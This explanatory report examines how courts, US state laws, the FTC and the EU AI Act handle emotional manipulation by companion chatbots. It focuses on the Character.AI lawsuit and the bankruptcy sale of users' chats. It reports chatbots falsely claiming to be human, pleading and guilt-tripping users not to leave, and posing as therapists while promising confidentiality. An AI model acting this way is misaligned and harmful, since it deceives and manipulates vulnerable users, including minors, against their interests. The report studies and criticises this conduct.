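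Mara improved while still taking the medication, which is evidence that the drug wasn't the only cause. But people also adjust to a drug over time, so her case alone can't settle the question.

The product test might show whether the instruction led to complaints. Suppose the provider had randomly assigned 50,000 users to a chatbot instructed to resist goodbyes and another 50,000 to the same chatbot without that instruction. In the following two months, 90 users in the first group complained of lost sleep, compared with 40 in the second. A difference that large would very rarely occur by chance, so the agency could conclude that the instruction led to more complaints. About 50 of the 90 would probably not have complained without it. Nobody could tell whether Mara was one of those 50, but the agency would have good grounds to make the provider remove the instruction.

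## Character.AI: lawsuits, bankruptcy and chat logs as evidence

American courts already have several of the powers that the imaginary agency used in Mara's case. A judge can order a company to keep its records and hand over internal documents, and make its staff answer questions under oath. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI, was the first prominent test of these powers on a companion app. The parties settled before a jury heard the evidence. The company later went bankrupt and put the app and its users' chats up for sale.

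### What Garcia alleged

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), her complaint alleged that Character.AI used an emotionally manipulative, humanlike chatbot to draw Setzer into a sexually exploitative relationship, and that the chatbot reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

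Press reports sometimes present such allegations as established fact. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Setzer died after a breakdown "closely tied" to his relationship with a character. This may be true, but no court has found that it is.

Garcia relied on several legal theories, of which three matter most here.

| Legal theory | What she would have had to prove | Where to look for evidence |
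|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A defective design or inadequate warnings caused the death | Design documents, age checks, product tests |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger, and this caused the death | Earlier complaints, internal warnings, flagged chats |
| Deceptive practices | The company misled consumers in a way that caused a loss | Characters' claims, marketing, notices in the app |

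All three require proof of causation, so none would have let Garcia win just by showing that the messages were manipulative.

### The ruling of May 2025 and the settlement

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the First Amendment protects the characters' messages as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims continue. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

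At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it contributed to Setzer's death. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, though they may find it persuasive.

Her distinction between the app's defects and the ideas expressed in it would be hard to apply to emotional manipulation. Leaving out an age check is clearly a design decision. A character's plea for the user not to leave looks more like expression, but if the company trained the model in a way that made such pleas more common, that training would also be a design decision. A plaintiff would need the company's training and testing records to prove this.

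In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others brought by families. They did not publish the terms. The Florida case formally ended in October, according to Jones.

A settlement can compensate a family and spare them a trial about their child's death, but this one left undecided whether a chatbot's output is speech, whether the app was defective and what caused the death. A settlement can also keep regulators, doctors and other parents from seeing the documents a company hands over before trial, because these often stay confidential.

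A state can still seek a public finding after families have settled. Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the founders as well as the company.

### What the chat logs can prove

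A complete log can show how attachment developed, including how often and at what hours a user wrote, and whether they began to describe the character as a partner or the only one who understood them. It also preserves the character's exact words. In messages that the *New York Times* published in 2024, Setzer mentioned thoughts of suicide. The character told him not to talk that way and wrote that it would die if it lost him. The reply discouraged him from hurting himself, but it was also emotionally deceptive, because the character claimed a need that software does not have.

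The log can also show a missed warning. According to the newspaper, Character.AI had not yet activated the pop-up that would later direct users who mentioned suicide to a helpline. An investigator would also need the company's safety records to find out whether it had noticed the danger. In 2026, state attorneys general disclosed that Character.AI had given risk scores to users it flagged (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). If a user had a high score and the company did nothing, the score would be evidence that the company had been warned. It would be weaker evidence of the user's condition, since many such flags can be false.

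Even the wording of a log can be disputed. After Garcia sued, Character.AI told reporters that the user had used a message-editing feature to make some of the character's replies explicit. No court tested this claim. Unlike screenshots, the provider's records might settle it if they included the original replies and the time of each edit.

Causation is harder to prove because the log covers only one part of a person's life. Garcia's complaint alleged that her son became withdrawn within about two months of starting to use the app. The app might have caused this, or he might have turned to it because he was already unhappy. A court can compare the log with medical records and the testimony of family, friends and teachers. In a civil case, the jury only has to decide whether the claim is more likely true than not. Its verdict would settle liability for one death but would not show how much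 the app raises the risk for other users.

### Characters that claimed to be human

In November 2026, the law scholar Andelka Phillips asked characters on several apps whether they were human. *The Ticker Tape* (Phillips) quotes their answers from screenshots. Two Character.AI characters, a time traveller and Oscar Wilde, said yes on 2 and 7 November, and Wilde complained that being human was "a tiresome duty". On Nastia, one character said it was "not quite human" and another said it was "fully flesh and blood". A Nomi character said it was definitely human, and a Kindroid character said it was "mostly" human. Only Pi plainly identified itself as an AI.

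Character.AI's characters could still claim to be human two years after Garcia sued, but seven conversations with hand-picked characters can't show how common such answers are.

Not every such claim is deceptive. Someone who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde has asked for a performance, and few people would think Wilde himself was replying. But they might wonder whether a living person is playing him, so "Are you human?" could be either part of the story or a sincere question. A tester can show that the question is sincere by adding, "I'm stepping out of the story. Is a person writing this?" If an AI answers yes to that, the answer is deceptive whatever character it is playing. Phillips came close to this test on Nomi by asking whether anyone on the platform was an AI. The character acknowledged being "a Nomi" but wrote that it could not tell whether it was truly an AI.

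Fiction also becomes deception when a user relies on it for a real decision. Jones quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised testers from consumer groups that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me". Someone could know that the therapist is software but still believe the promise and disclose a real illness, and the disclosure would be stored on the company's servers.

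Character.AI displays a notice telling users that its characters are AI and that they should treat the characters' messages as fiction. This gives the company a defence against the charge that it hides what users are talking to, but it does much less to prevent attachment. The *New York Times* reported that Setzer knew his character was not a real person. The notice also doesn't clearly correct a character's promise of confidentiality, because users have to work out for themselves that the promise is fiction too. The app would be safer if it broke character whenever someone sincerely asked whether it is human or who can read the chat. Some American states now require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

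### How the chats came up for sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company deal with its debts, and often sell its assets, under a court's supervision. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that the chief executive, Colin Adams, attributed the filing in a sworn declaration to legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and investors' worries about litigation. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

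A bankruptcy filing generally pauses private lawsuits against the company, and people with claims then compete with other creditors for what is left. This can put a family suing over harm from the app in conflict with its other users, because the family might recover more if the app sold for a higher price, and part of the app's value lies in those users' accounts and chats.

Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without users' data, so Character.AI needed another buyer for the app itself. On 14 November, it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed the day before, as the opening bidder, at $10 million in cash plus assumed liabilities.

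### The dispute over privacy

The U.S. Trustee, who supervises bankruptcies for the Justice Department, asked the court on 27 October to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman would give independent advice on what data the company could sell and under what conditions. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that 39 states and Washington, D.C. also asked for one.

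The Trustee called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" in the filing, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The Trustee also noted that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was already trying to sell its assets. Like Jones, the Trustee drew attention to the characters' promises, including one character's assurance to a user that it would share nothing without "explicit permission".

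Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, describes a dispute over the wording of the company's policy. The policy allowed the company to "disclose" certain information in a sale of its assets, but the Trustee argued that this did not clearly allow it to sell the information. The company replied that the policy did permit the sale, so the law did not require an ombudsman. On 30 October, the judge only encouraged the company to consider one. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) announced that by 18 November the court had ordered the appointment and the Trustee had chosen the privacy lawyer Lucy Thomson. Her report to the court is not public, according to KIberblick's *Character.AI pleite* (2026).

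The states then objected to the sale itself. In their filing of 20 November, 42 attorneys general said the sale would include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the records include sexual conversations and messages about self-harm and eating disorders, some written to characters posing as therapists or doctors. Each chat is linked to the user's profile, IP address and any risk score.

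The company had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so many of the 21 million accounts must be dormant or duplicates. People who stopped using the app years ago are unlikely to see a notice posted on it, even though their old chats may be part of the sale.

The attorneys general also complained that Character.AI had told bidders, but not the court, the states or users, about its safety failures and possible legal trouble.

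Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract of 16 November required a court order letting the chats move without users' further consent and protecting the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. The company's promises to the buyer about privacy consents and age checks would expire when the sale closed. The states added that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data and could pass the data on.

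Privacy advocates differed on how bankruptcy affects a company's promises. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, compared bankruptcy to a free way out of all privacy obligations. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the earlier policy would bind a buyer unless users agreed to a change. The contract seems closer to Schroeder's account, but users' protection will depend on the terms the judge approves.

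### The auction and its terms

The judge let the opening bid stand on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. Harrison Dupré reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. The company valued the bid at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December to decide whether to approve the sale, which the company expects to close around 31 December.

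In its announcement, Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. The new owner will run the app, and the chats will move with it so that users can keep their accounts, characters and histories. This benefits people who would be distressed to lose a companion. The company also promises that the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. That promise meets a central objection from the states, but it leaves several gaps.

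The company can exclude only the minors it recognises, and a 14-year-old who gave a false birth date may be recorded as an adult. The announcement also does not make clear whether the promise covers people who chatted as children and have since turned 18. The sale includes the AI models, which may have learned from children's chats. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella), but this could not remove earlier conversations from any models already trained on them.

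Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. The court may be able to find this out, because the company told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. Jones also points to a 2022 case in which the Federal Trade Commission ordered the weight-loss company WW and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built from young children's data.

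### Preserving evidence without exposing users

The announcement does not cover what will happen to the minors' records that the buyer will not receive. Deleting them would protect the minors' privacy, but it could also destroy evidence for families who have not yet sued.

| Who | What they may want | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Injured user or bereaved family | A complete, unedited log | Someone else deletes it first |
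| Other users | Deletion, or a refusal to let their chats move | Evidence of a wider pattern disappears |
| Buyer and creditors | A transfer with few conditions | Private confessions become a commercial asset |
| Regulator or researcher | Records from many users | Investigators read chats without consent |

People use their right to delete data when they hear about a sale. After the genetic-testing company 23andMe entered bankruptcy in 2025, about 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. If the Character.AI users with the worst experiences were the most likely to delete their accounts, the remaining chats would make the app look safer than it was.

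A preservation rule could begin with records that contain few confessions, such as old model versions, characters' hidden instructions, product test results and safety decisions. The bankrupt company could give copies to an independent custodian and set aside part of the sale price for storage. This would also reduce a problem with Jones's remedy, since destroying a model would prevent investigators from testing how it behaved. The custodian could keep a sealed copy for tests after everyone else had deleted theirs, but would have to protect any personal data the model had retained.

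Private chats need a narrower rule, because keeping every chat indefinitely in case someone sues would make the right to delete almost worthless. The custodian could keep chats connected to a lawsuit, a complaint or a serious safety flag, and delete them once the deadline for legal claims had passed. It could delete other users' chats immediately. Some flags will be wrong, so the company should tell flagged users that it is keeping a sealed copy and let them challenge this.

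Users should be able to download their own histories, including edits and timestamps, before a sale. Deciding what relatives may see is harder. A bereaved parent may need a child's log to find out what happened, but the child may have confided in the chatbot about that parent or about a friend who is still alive. A judge or independent reviewer could release the log for the relevant period with details about other people removed, and keep the full version sealed in case either side disputes the cuts. The buyer doesn't need the sealed copies or the risk scores to run the app, so it should not receive them, except for the score of a user who stays with the app and agrees that the new owner may use it for safety.

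## United States: state reporting laws, attorneys general and the FTC

Private lawsuits such as Garcia's produce evidence only after someone has been hurt and has found a lawyer. Many states now also impose duties on providers before anyone is hurt. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counts 16 state chatbot bills that became law between January and July 2026. Congress had passed none by then. The state laws differ in whether they forbid emotional manipulation and whether anyone outside the company learns about it.

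### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. Because this definition depends on what a system can do rather than how it is advertised, it could include ChatGPT as well as Replika. The bill excludes bots used only for purposes like customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that can't discuss much beyond the game, and simple smart speakers. JCOTS reports that some analysts think the long list of exemptions may let mainstream chatbots avoid the law.

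A provider must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. It must publish details of the protocol on its website. If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours, remind the user of this and suggest a break. For these users, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

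From 1 July 2027, each provider must also report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report has three parts:

- the number of crisis referrals the provider issued in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions

The office will post data from the reports online, but the number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it depends partly on how well each app detects users in crisis. Suppose two apps each have 10,000 conversations a year in which someone mentions suicide. If one detects 9,000 of them and issues 9,000 referrals, while the other detects only 3,000, the first will appear to have three times as many users in crisis. The provider must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but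 it doesn't have to report how many users it has, how many cases its classifier misses or what happened after a referral. The statute gives the office no power to inspect chats.

The report would contain nothing about manipulation or dependence. If a character told Mara that it would lie awake until she came back, and she then slept four hours a night for months, the report would include neither fact. A provider couldn't volunteer this information in the report, because SB 243 limits it to the three listed items.

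The final law dropped two requirements that would have given the public more information. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft required providers to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up the subject itself. The second number would have measured the chatbot's behaviour, which a count of referrals does not. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill also once required regular independent audits, with a published summary of the findings.

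SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The minimum is useful because distress is hard to measure in dollars. But the injury must result from a breach of SB 243 itself, which has no general ban on emotional manipulation. If the app had told Mara it was AI and followed its crisis protocol, she would probably have to sue over the guilt trips under another law.

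California added protections for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law requires measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. By default, the law limits children to an hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Providers must also publish annual child safety risk assessments and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). An auditor checking whether a chatbot encourages reliance will have to examine the kind of behaviour that SB 243's report omits, though only towards children.

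### New York and Connecticut

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires a crisis protocol and a notice that the user is not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and every three hours during a long one. The law requires no reports and does not mention manipulation. It defines a companion narrowly, as a system that remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a personal dialogue, so a provider might avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions.

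New York passed a much stricter law for minors in 2026, and its first law remains in place. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new law on 28 October. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, including emotional appeals, flattery, claims to have human emotions, encouragement to keep the conversations secret, and the use of personal information the user shared in an earlier session. The law covers nearly any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for narrow business uses.

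Providers may offer these features to adults, but only after checking their age with an approved or reasonable method. A user's own statement that they are an adult is not enough. Mara's companion could therefore ask about the sister she mentioned last week only after the provider had verified that Mara was an adult. This protects children who lie about their age, but it also requires adults to prove that they are adults.

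Connecticut enacted SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. The law's rules on AI companions, set out in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), require providers to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human to users of any age, including when someone asks. Such measures would have to prevent claims like those of the Character.AI characters that told Phillips in November that they were human.

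Connecticut also lists eight manipulative techniques in its rules for minors. One is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete their account. Others include excessive praise, isolating users from family or friends, and asking for a purchase to keep the relationship going. These closely match what researchers found in apps' responses to goodbyes and in reviews of Replika. The list does not include the "one more thing" hook, which kept people talking longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. An investigator would have to argue that the hook falls under a broader ban on statements designed to discourage a break.

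| | California SB 243 | New York 2025 | Connecticut SB 5 | New York 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Limits on emotional manipulation | None specific | None specific | Eight techniques, for minors | Emotional appeals, flattery and more, unless an age check shows the user is an adult |
| Information for the state | Annual crisis report from July 2027 | No routine report | No routine report in the companion rules | Public complaints |
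| Who can sue | Injured people | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The two laws that take effect in January require different evidence. Connecticut's applies to techniques "intended to extend interaction", and compliance depends on whether the provider took preventive measures that met industry standards. One manipulative message in a child's log would not prove a violation, so the attorney general would need design documents and test results. New York's law defines most of its forbidden features by what the chatbot writes, so a log could prove much of a case without evidence of what the company intended.

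New York's law could forbid harmless replies. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of its categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. For example, the law bans personal opinions, and a homework assistant that wrote "I think your second paragraph is stronger" might be expressing one. The attorney general can issue rules to clarify such cases. The attorney general can also seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

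New York's attorney general must also run a website where the public can submit complaints. New York's law is the only one of the four that creates a public channel for reporting emotional manipulation. But it doesn't specify which questions the complaint form should include, and it doesn't require a provider to preserve the chats, the model version or the hidden instructions when someone complains.

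### What the FTC can do

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which also applies to AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to mislead anyone. If the product is aimed at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC judges the practice by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

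The FTC could use this against Mara's companion by arguing that the companion's claim to lie awake leads users to believe it needs them, and that this belief keeps them paying. The company would answer that reasonable adults know a character is fictional. Surveys of the app's users, or an experiment comparing subscriptions with and without such claims, would be better evidence than the message alone.

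A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This definition could cover pressure that deceives nobody. But under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional impact alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Money lost to a manipulative sales prompt, or a documented risk to health, would make a stronger case than distress. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair practices, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates the order.

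The complaint against Replika relies on the same law. In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate the app. They alleged that its advertising misrepresented research on its benefits, and that its design encouraged emotional dependence, partly by promoting paid upgrades during intimate conversations. The last allegation is more credible because 93 app store reviews described a similar sales tactic, but the company's payment records would show how often it happened. The FTC doesn't have to act on a complaint. Individual users usually report to the agency through its general fraud form, which was not designed to record a relationship with a chatbot.

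In September 2025, the FTC used another power, which lets it demand written answers from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. According to JCOTS, it questioned Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, create and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, protect children, and use what people tell their chatbots. It also asked what they tell users and parents about the risks.

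These questions cover much of what outside researchers can't see. However, of the six apps in the study of goodbyes, only Character.AI's provider received an order. That leaves out PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates of manipulative replies. A report based on the answers could therefore miss some of the worst conduct, even if it describes the largest companies well.

JCOTS's account, published eleven months after the orders, mentions no findings from them. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and took until September 2024 to publish its report. At that pace, the findings on companions would appear in 2029, when the products would probably be very different. An interim report with each company's test methods and complaint numbers would be more useful to parents and state officials.

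The FTC confirmed a wider AI investigation on 30 September 2026, but this does not establish that any company broke the law. If the investigation leads to enforcement, the FTC can demand documents and sworn testimony, but it usually keeps this material confidential until it brings a case or settles.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, which often resemble the FTC's. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to JCOTS, the state alleges that their promotion of ChatGPT led ordinary consumers to believe it had clinical expertise and accuracy. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that the chatbot hurt children and deceived adults, according to Levy's account of New York's law.

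Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) dates the eight states' action to 14 October. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. That reply addresses protecting children but not the claim that the company misled adults. Better protections now would also not show whether earlier versions were as safe as the company had suggested.

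These suits may be easier to prove than a claim that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A state can often win a deception case by showing that a company's claims were likely to mislead consumers, without proving that they injured a specific person. The state would need the advertisements, evidence of how people understood them, and records of what OpenAI knew about the product's safety. Proving that the chatbot caused delusions would still be as difficult as it is in the clinical cases.

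Other officials have brought even narrower claims. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character named Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". It is much easier to establish that a character claimed to be a psychiatrist than that it manipulated someone, because the chat alone is enough evidence. But a provider could fix that problem by removing the title while leaving the character just as manipulative.

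### What investigators can compel

Attorneys general and the FTC can often demand a company's records before they sue, and a court can order the company to produce more afterwards. They can therefore obtain evidence that independent researchers can get only if the company cooperates.

| Question | What researchers can use | What investigators can demand |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the app resist goodbyes? | Test accounts and donated chats | Logs from all users |
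| Did the company design it to? | The wording of the replies | Hidden instructions, design documents and staff testimony |
| Does it keep people talking? | Experiments on a chatbot they built | The company's own product tests |
| Did the company know of harm? | Public statements | Complaints, safety flags and internal research |

Connecticut's intent requirement would be much easier to meet if a product test showed that guilt trips lengthened sessions and managers then released the version that used them.

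These powers don't guarantee a good measurement. Lawyers look for evidence that a company broke the law, and fifty terrible conversations may persuade a jury without showing whether they are typical. To estimate how often such conversations happen, an investigator would also need a random sample. Courts can narrow overly broad demands, and there need to be strict limits on who reads users' chats with their companions. JCOTS adds that attorneys general are often short of staff and that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law.

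Settlements can also keep the evidence from the public, as they did in the Character.AI cases. A state could reduce this problem by settling only if the test results and complaint figures are published, with users' details removed.

### The dispute over acting now

JCOTS finds little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional and relational harm across the population. Most studies are small or short, and many can't rule out other explanations. JCOTS still recommends legislation, because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies hold the information needed to find out why. It also cites social media, where it concludes that voluntary promises mostly failed and a lack of public data delayed action.

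Its evidence for some of the harms is weaker than the summary suggests. For example, it relies on Moore and colleagues' study of 19 users' chat logs, and repeats that study's doubtful figure for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts. These weaknesses make it harder to decide which features to ban, but they don't undermine the case for collecting better data.

Virginia's legislature considered two bills on reporting harm linked to chatbots, but sent both to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study instead of passing them. HB 635 would have required providers to let users report adverse incidents and to publish an anonymised catalogue of those incidents, along with safety test findings and quarterly figures. SB 796 would have given providers 15 days to tell the attorney general about any known death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency linked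 to a chatbot. It would also have required them to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent.

The two reporting systems would work better together. A provider may never learn that a user went to hospital unless the user or a relative reports it, and reports in a public catalogue may not be investigated if no official body receives them. Like medical adverse event systems, both could flag possible harms but not measure how often they occur. SB 796 would have covered only providers with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, which would leave out small apps with risky characters.

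JCOTS now proposes that providers send incident reports to two state health agencies and file an annual report on users' complaints. Local mental health services would record crises linked to digital products, and JCOTS would review the quality of all this information after a year. It also recommends banning designs that make it harder to leave a chat than to stay, for adults as well as minors. The evidence for that ban is stronger than for most others, because experiments have shown that chatbot replies that discourage leaving keep people talking against their stated wishes.

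In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America led a group of organisations in asking the FTC and state officials to investigate "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The organisations argued that the characters falsely claimed to be licensed and promised confidentiality that the companies' terms did not provide. Existing law already forbids many false claims of this kind, so regulators could act without waiting for long-term studies to prove lasting harm. This argument is less useful against a character that constantly pleads for attention but makes no false claims.

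The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, warns that state legislation could produce a patchwork of ineffective rules. Differences among the laws above give this warning some support. After an hour of continuous chat, a 16-year-old might be due a reminder in Connecticut but not under New York's 2025 law, and would reach the default limit in California. A large provider could adopt the strictest rule everywhere, but a small one might struggle to track every definition. Reminders that a chatbot is not human may also do little to prevent attachment.

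A single federal law would make the rules uniform but not necessarily effective. The SAFE BOTs Act, one of several bills in Congress, would stop states from passing laws on the same matters. It would require disclosures and break reminders for minors, and a four-year study of chatbots' effects on their mental health. If Congress blocked the states' stronger rules and adopted only the reminders, the law might be ineffective. The study would help more than the reminders, particularly if providers had to supply data for it.

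ITIF's concern is a better argument against detailed bans than against reporting. States could agree on one incident form and one set of definitions, as they already do in some other areas, even if they disagree about what chatbots may say. States also need less evidence to require reports than to ban a feature, because the reports are meant to provide evidence about which features should be banned. Reporting would still impose costs and privacy risks, so states should begin with serious incidents and complaints instead of requiring providers to monitor every user for signs of dependence.

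The current laws also concentrate on children. JCOTS attributes this partly to a presidential order that discouraged burdensome state AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS also finds documented harm among adults. An adult such as Mara could complain to the FTC or her attorney general, but none of the four laws in the table would require the provider to report to either that its character had been begging her to stay.

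## Europe: the EU ban on harmful manipulation and the UK regulator's research

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025. It protects adults as well as minors, unlike most American state limits on manipulation. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and that would be hard to prove against a companion app.

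### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(a) also requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made.

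The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that they are non-binding. The guidelines recommend reading the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

Under the guidelines, a technique counts as "purposefully" manipulative if it is designed to undermine free choice or objectively aims to, so an authority doesn't have to prove what the designers wanted. This can cover a technique that a model learned from its training data or from people's ratings without anyone intending it. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, as long as the company has taken appropriate precautions against likely harm. The guidelines also cover influence that people notice but can't resist, so an open guilt trip could qualify.

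Psychological harm counts, although it can build up slowly and is difficult to measure, according to the guidelines. One of their examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. Another is a companion app that falls outside the ban because its humanlike design makes it more engaging but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The two apps could look identical to a tester because they differ mainly in their effect on users.

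### Applying the ban to one app

Suppose Mara lives in Dublin and is lonely, and her companion pleads with her whenever she says goodbye. The other facts are the same as in the imaginary agency's investigation, including the company's instruction to resist goodbyes and the new medication that can disturb sleep.

| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | Evidence | Where proof could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | The chat log and the hidden instruction | Without the instruction, the company could call the pleas incidental |
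| Distorted behaviour | She stayed after 31 of 40 pleas | She might have stayed anyway, or the effect might be too small |
| Significant harm | Her doctor's record of short sleep | The harm might count as temporary |
| Causal link | She slept better after she stopped | The medication could explain her poor sleep |

The technique is the easiest element to prove. "I'll lie awake until you're back" is false, and the instruction shows that the company wanted users to stay. The company could still argue that an adult knows a character's feelings are fictional.

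To show distortion, an authority needs evidence of a substantial effect on behaviour. It would normally consider the average person in the group the app affects. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues would help, but the pleas they tested kept people for only a minute or two, which the company could call a minor influence. The guidelines also let an authority consider a specific individual when the manipulation is personalised, which is useful against a companion that remembers what Mara has told it.

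Whether the harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the person is. Short-term, reversible effects may count for less unless they happen often. Mara recovered, but she had slept badly night after night. The guidelines mention insomnia as a possible result of addictive design, but they don't specify how much lost sleep would count as significant harm.

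Causation may be the weakest element. The guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control, such as depression caused by events in the user's private life. The company would argue that this exclusion applies to Mara's medication.

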